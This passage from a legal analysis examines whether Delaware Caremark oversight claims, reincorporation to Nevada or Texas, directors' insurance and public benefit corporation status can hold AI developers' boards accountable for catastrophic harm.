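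The exception for other records has helped some shareholders. In *Moran*, Wright ordered nearly everything the shareholder wanted, though only after the company had failed to defend itself and Wright had accepted the shareholder's allegations as true. In *Richards*, a contested case, Mitchell ordered extra financial records. By then Richards was only trying to value his shares, and he had an expert who could say exactly which figures were missing. A shareholder investigating a board's state of mind can rarely identify the missing records so precisely.

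This evidence suggests that the expectation is right about warnings directors received informally and mostly wrong about those in their board papers, although no court has yet tested it in an oversight case. SB 21 may hurt claims against executives most. A head of research who buries a test result will do it in internal messages, which are not on the list, and the board's minutes may not mention it. Shareholders would then depend on whistleblowers, regulators or documents disclosed in someone else's lawsuit.

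### What Nevada and Texas law would change

The law of the state of incorporation governs directors' duties, even if a shareholder sues elsewhere, so a company that reincorporates in another state changes the rules for its directors' future conduct. Delaware has made leaving fairly easy. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), its Supreme Court held that directors who move a company to Nevada do not have to prove the move is fair merely because it may reduce their future liability. No lawsuit was pending or threatened in that case, so the ruling gives less protection to directors who move a company just after a disaster.

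Under section 78.138 of Nevada's statutes, directors and officers are liable in damages only for breaches of duty that involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. The protection applies automatically unless the company's articles provide for greater liability, and it covers disloyalty as well as carelessness.

This would not necessarily end Caremark claims. Directors who know that they are neglecting their duty may well be guilty of intentional misconduct, and directors who knowingly break a safety law are liable in either state. The outcome is less certain for boards like Blue Bell's. Delaware judges will infer bad faith when a board has no system for monitoring a mission-critical risk, but a Nevada judge might want more direct proof that the directors knew they were doing wrong. Executives would gain more clearly, because a Delaware company can still sue them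 for gross negligence, while Nevada's statute normally rules out damages for it.

Texas passed its own law, SB 29, in 2025. Courts there now presume that the directors of listed companies acted properly. *The Rise of 'DExit'* (Egan 2026) presents this presumption as an attraction for companies. To recover damages, a shareholder must overcome it and prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of the law. Texas also has no futility exception, so the shareholder must always ask the board to act before suing.

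SB 29 has a provision that could matter even more. It lets a listed company require a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for derivative suits, whereas Delaware has no such threshold. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% is a $30 billion stake. Some AI developers are in that range. CLS Blue Sky Blog lists a November 2026 *Financial Times* headline about Anthropic, a Delaware company, targeting a $1.4 trillion valuation in its IPO. The pension funds that usually bring these cases own far less than 3%. A few large asset managers own enough, but they very rarely sue directors. At a company that size, the threshold could in practice end derivative suits, whatever the directors had done.

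### How many companies have left?

Some large companies have left Delaware, but not many. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026) found that the state lost a net 11 large public companies between the start of 2024 and mid-2025, after gaining four in the previous two years. The pace then picked up. By mid-2026, companies had announced 29 moves to Nevada and Texas that year, compared with 36 in all of 2025, according to Daily Journal's *The Race for Corporate America*. Some of these companies came from other states, including ExxonMobil, one of the largest, which left New Jersey after 144 years (Walter, *ExxonMobil Left New Jersey for Texas*, 2026).

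More than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are still incorporated in Delaware, according to Husch Blackwell's *DEXIT*. Research discussed in Dunshee (2026) found that Delaware was the only state with a statistically significant rise in new corporations in 2025.

SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is Delaware's clearest loss among AI developers. It went public in June 2026 as a Texas corporation, so Texas law governs its directors' duties, and SB 29 allows the company to set a minimum shareholding for bringing derivative suits. Musk controls most of the votes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta are Delaware corporations. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reports that the Court of Chancery has set a January hearing in a dispute over Meta's plan to create nonvoting shares. Roblox, whose leaders face the Delaware suit over child safety, has moved to Nevada, according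 to Foley & Lardner.

The developers still in Delaware could leave too. Most of the companies that moved in 2025 had a large or controlling shareholder, according to *The State of US Reincorporations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). Meta and Alphabet fit that description because their founders hold most of the votes. If Delaware's judges began holding AI boards liable, those founders would have a stronger reason to leave, and outside shareholders could not outvote them.

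Texas has become less predictable, however. In November 2026 its voters replaced all three judges on the 15th Court of Appeals with Democrats. That court hears appeals from the state's business courts. Voters also elected a Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, who will choose the business court judges in 2028. Justin Fox's *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (Newsday, 2026) predicts that the results will strengthen Delaware's position. The new judges cannot repeal SB 29, and Republicans still control the state senate and the Texas Supreme Court. But Texas has few precedents on directors' duties, so the new appeals judges will help set early precedent on what counts as intentional misconduct by the board of a company like SpaceX.

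## Could a successful claim address catastrophic or widely spread AI harm?

Even a successful Caremark claim would do little for the people an AI disaster harms, because the directors or their insurers pay the company, not the victims. A better argument for these claims is that fear of them makes boards more careful. But directors can lose only what they own, so that fear does not grow with the size of the disaster.

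### Who gets the money

After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing shareholders, not the victims' families, brought the derivative suit. Aneiros and Woody, in *Caremark's Butterfly Effect*, stress how strange this looks to anyone outside corporate law, since the injured party in the suit was Boeing itself. The directors' insurers paid the company $237.5 million to settle the suit.

Defenders can reply that victims have other remedies. The families could sue Boeing directly, and its 2021 agreement with the Justice Department included a $500 million fund for them. This is a fair answer for a plane crash, where everyone knows who made the aircraft and the law recognizes claims for wrongful death. But direct suits are less useful for much of the harm people expect from AI, and a Caremark claim would not compensate the victims they leave out. American courts usually refuse damages for purely financial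 losses when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. A wave of AI-assisted fraud might also cost each of its millions of victims too little to justify a lawsuit.

Victims might benefit indirectly if the disaster bankrupted the company. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 2007 that creditors of an insolvent company can bring derivative suits, and people with valid claims against the company are creditors. Victims, lenders and suppliers would share whatever the directors paid.

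### How much money

Suppose an AI developer's directors knowingly break a safety law to release a model, and attackers use it to cut off electricity across several states. Outsiders lose $500 billion. The company pays them $20 billion in compensation and has no other losses. A Caremark claim covers only the company's loss, so it could recover at most $20 billion for the company and none of the outsiders' remaining $480 billion in losses.

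The value of the claim therefore depends on how much other laws make the company pay. If the victims had no legal right to compensation and no regulator fined the company, the directors would have cost it almost nothing. The claim would then be worth almost nothing, even though outsiders had lost $500 billion.

Shareholders also tend to recover much less than the company lost. Meta's shareholders sued over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which outsiders harvested Facebook users' data. They wanted Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former leaders to repay $8 billion, including a $5.1 billion federal fine, according to DLA Piper's *Settlement reached in Meta investors suit over privacy violations* (2025). It was the first Caremark trial involving a public company, but the parties settled at the start of the second day. Meta received $190 million, according to the *Case Study* by the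 plaintiffs' law firm, Scott+Scott. That was about 2.4% of what the shareholders had sought.

At that rate, the developer in the example would recover $475 million, less than a thousandth of what outsiders lost. One settlement is a poor basis for a forecast, however. A founder might also be able to pay much more than an ordinary director; Zuckerberg's Meta shares, for example, were worth about $67.6 billion at the time of a later suit. But most of an AI founder's wealth is probably in the company's shares, which could lose much of their value in the disaster.

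### Who really pays

Aneiros and Woody write that directors' exposure in derivative suits can be "extremely high," because the company typically cannot reimburse them for a settlement or judgment. Under section 145 of the Delaware Code, the company may cover their legal expenses if they acted in good faith. If a court finds them liable, the company also needs court approval to pay those expenses.

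But the same section lets a company insure its directors even against liabilities it could not reimburse. Since 2022, the company has been able to use a captive insurer, which LexBlog describes as a wholly owned subsidiary that the company funds. If a captive pays for a settlement, the money the company recovers is largely its own.

A captive's policy must exclude knowing violations of law, but only once a final court ruling has established the violation. The directors in the example could settle before judgment and keep their coverage, even though they knowingly broke the law. The plaintiffs also have a reason to settle, since a verdict of bad faith might leave them with no insurance money to collect.

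Insurance can still create some pressure for safety. Aneiros and Woody find that insurers have begun to treat the board as central to managing a company's risks. An insurer could charge more to cover a developer whose board never hears about safety, or refuse to cover it. The higher price would hardly matter to the richest developers. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public. A refusal would matter more, because outside directors might not serve without insurance.

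### Whose interests count

Most large investors own shares in hundreds of companies. If an AI disaster damaged the whole economy, they could lose far more on their other shares than on their shares in the developer. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that directors therefore owe a duty to shareholders as diversified investors and must consider how their decisions affect the economy. He accused Meta of harming teenagers' mental health and public debate in pursuit of engagement, and noted that it had spent $44 billion buying back shares in 2021, compared with the $5 billion its board cited for safety.

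Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) dismissed the suit in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, holding that directors must try to increase the long-term value of their own company, not of everything its shareholders own. Externalities, meaning harm that a business causes to others without paying for it, are a matter for other kinds of law, such as regulation or taxes. If McRitchie had won, directors' duty to shareholders would have come close to a duty to society, and oversight claims could have covered much more of the harm from AI.

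Suppose the developer in the example expects to earn $1 billion from the release and thinks there is a 1% chance of the disaster. The company's expected cost is 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million, so the release looks profitable. Outsiders' expected cost, after compensation, is 1% of $480 billion, or $4.8 billion. If the release is lawful, a board that honestly approves it on these figures has done what Delaware law requires.

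The conflict shrinks if the disaster would also destroy the company. For a developer worth $2 trillion, a 1% chance of ruin costs shareholders an expected $20 billion, far more than the release would earn. A board that thinks only of its shareholders should refuse the release, though it might still accept risks that outsiders would not.

*McRitchie* leaves directors free to be more careful than this. Laster wrote that they can and should consider effects on society when these bear on the company's long-term value, since a company that becomes a "pariah" will not prosper for long. A company can also write a broader duty into its charter. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) agrees that directors have no duty to reduce externalities for the sake of diversified shareholders, but raises the concern that the opinion's broad wording casts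 doubt on their freedom to do so.

### When the suit comes

A Caremark claim normally follows the harm, often by years. The Meta case took more than seven years to settle, and an AI developer would replace its models many times in that period. The first disaster of its kind may also have no earlier warning similar enough to count as a red flag. After the most extreme catastrophes, there might be no court left to hear the case. These objections follow from how the remedy works and apply to almost any suit for damages.

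The best reply is that smaller accidents often come first. The Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019 followed a Lion Air crash that Aneiros and Woody attribute to the same system failure. In the first Boeing suit, Zurn treated the Lion Air crash as a red flag the board had ignored. A modest AI accident could likewise put directors on notice, and a suit over it might force changes before anything worse happened. But the two crashes were only five months apart, so directors would have had to act long before any court ruled on the first crash to prevent the second.

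### Does public benefit status fill the gap?

*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the public benefit named in the company's charter and the interests of people the company materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, states its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This sounds much like the duty McRitchie wanted for Meta.

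Directors have only a weak duty to balance outsiders' interests under section 365 of Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. They owe no duty to the outsiders themselves, and they satisfy their duties to the company and its shareholders if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Unless a director has a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise, failing to balance these interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under an exculpation clause. Owning shares in the company does not by itself create a conflict.

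As worded, the section protects directors even when they deliberately fail to balance, which would otherwise be bad faith. A shareholder would therefore do better to bring an ordinary Caremark claim that the directors consciously failed to monitor a risk to the company itself.

Anthropic could have reversed this default in its charter, which would make directors personally liable for some failures to consider the public. The description of its governance at the front of the S-1 mentions no such provision, though a summary might well leave it out.

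Shareholders would have little trouble meeting the minimum holding. Under section 367, plaintiffs enforcing the balancing duty must together own 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on Nasdaq in November 2026, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). At that price, 2% of the company would cost over $40 billion, but $2 million would buy about 18,000 shares, which many pension funds could hold. OpenAI's shareholders would need the full 2% unless its shares were also listed.

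These shareholders could still seek an injunction, but the statute requires the company to report on its public benefit only once every two years, so they might hear of a decision too late.

Public benefit status may also help an ordinary Caremark claim. If a company's charter commits it to responsible AI, its directors can hardly deny that safety is mission-critical. Anthropic's S-1 warns investors of "existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. A warning this general would not count as a red flag, but it would make it harder for directors to explain why they had no system for keeping themselves informed about safety.

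Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that Delaware law "expressly permits" directors of a public benefit corporation to balance profit with the public benefit. These directors could therefore delay a lucrative model over safety concerns with less fear that shareholders would sue them.

Both companies have added controls that do not depend on lawsuits. Anthropic's trust elects three of the company's seven directors and nominates a fourth, but Ortutay reports that the fourth needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trust cannot make everyday decisions and might not be able to remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule it. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it promised Delaware's attorney general that its directors would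 consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. This promise goes further than the statute, and the attorney general can press the company to keep it without waiting for shareholders to lose money.

### What the threat of a suit can achieve

Settlements can change how a company is run. Boeing's settlement created an ombudsperson program and set requirements for directors' safety experience and for reporting. Meta's reformed its whistleblower program, its standards for directors' independence and its insider trading policies. The Meta reforms that Scott+Scott highlights mostly concern general governance, not the handling of users' data, which was the subject of the case. But a better whistleblower program could be valuable at an AI developer, where staff may see a dangerous test result long before the board does.

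Fear of a suit probably matters more than any settlement. A director who knows that the easiest way to lose is to have no reporting system will want such a system, and setting it up costs little. Aneiros and Woody describe the standard that courts applied for most of the doctrine's history as "not nothing." Even this low standard could help at a company whose board never discusses safety, but it adds little at a company that already has a committee and regular briefings, because its directors are already fairly safe from liability.

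History suggests that oversight duties work best alongside other penalties. Aneiros and Woody cite the law professor Jennifer Arlen, who argues that directors had little reason to care about compliance in the early 1960s, when companies faced few serious consequences for breaking the law. By the mid-1990s, the growth of corporate criminal liability had given them a reason. By the same logic, an AI developer's board will pay more attention to safety if the company faces large fines or damages. A Caremark claim can then make directors personally liable for part of the company's losses.

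Personal liability adds little deterrence as disasters become very large. A director with $50 million and good insurance faces about the same personal loss whether the disaster costs $1 billion or $500 billion. If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, though directors would still have reason to be careful for their own sake.

Litigation can also uncover information. The Meta case produced 37 depositions and more than nine million pages of documents, and the court sanctioned former executive Sheryl Sandberg for destroying emails. But the documents were confidential, and the case settled days before Zuckerberg was due to testify. Much of what McRitchie alleged about Meta came instead from documents that a whistleblower had leaked to the press.

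### What critics would add

Some critics want duties that apply before any harm occurs, in addition to lawsuits afterward. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen would require AI companies to have a board safety committee. Shareholders would then not have to prove that a board without one acted in bad faith. A committee would not guarantee good decisions, since Boeing had one when it delivered an aircraft with missing bolts.

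*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans et al., 2025) proposes a regime of safety documentation and liability for frontier developers that borrows from fields such as nuclear energy and aviation. Documentation would let regulators and courts see what a developer had tested and what it knew, without relying on a leak or a shareholder's request for board minutes. Liability to victims would more directly address the $480 billion that a Caremark claim leaves out. It would also strengthen Caremark claims, because a company that must compensate more people has more to recover from the directors responsible.

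Even so, a developer cannot pay $500 billion it does not have. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund that compensates the public. A similar arrangement for AI would pay victims even if the developer responsible went bankrupt. But the nuclear system provides roughly $16 billion, which would cover only about 3% of the losses in the example.
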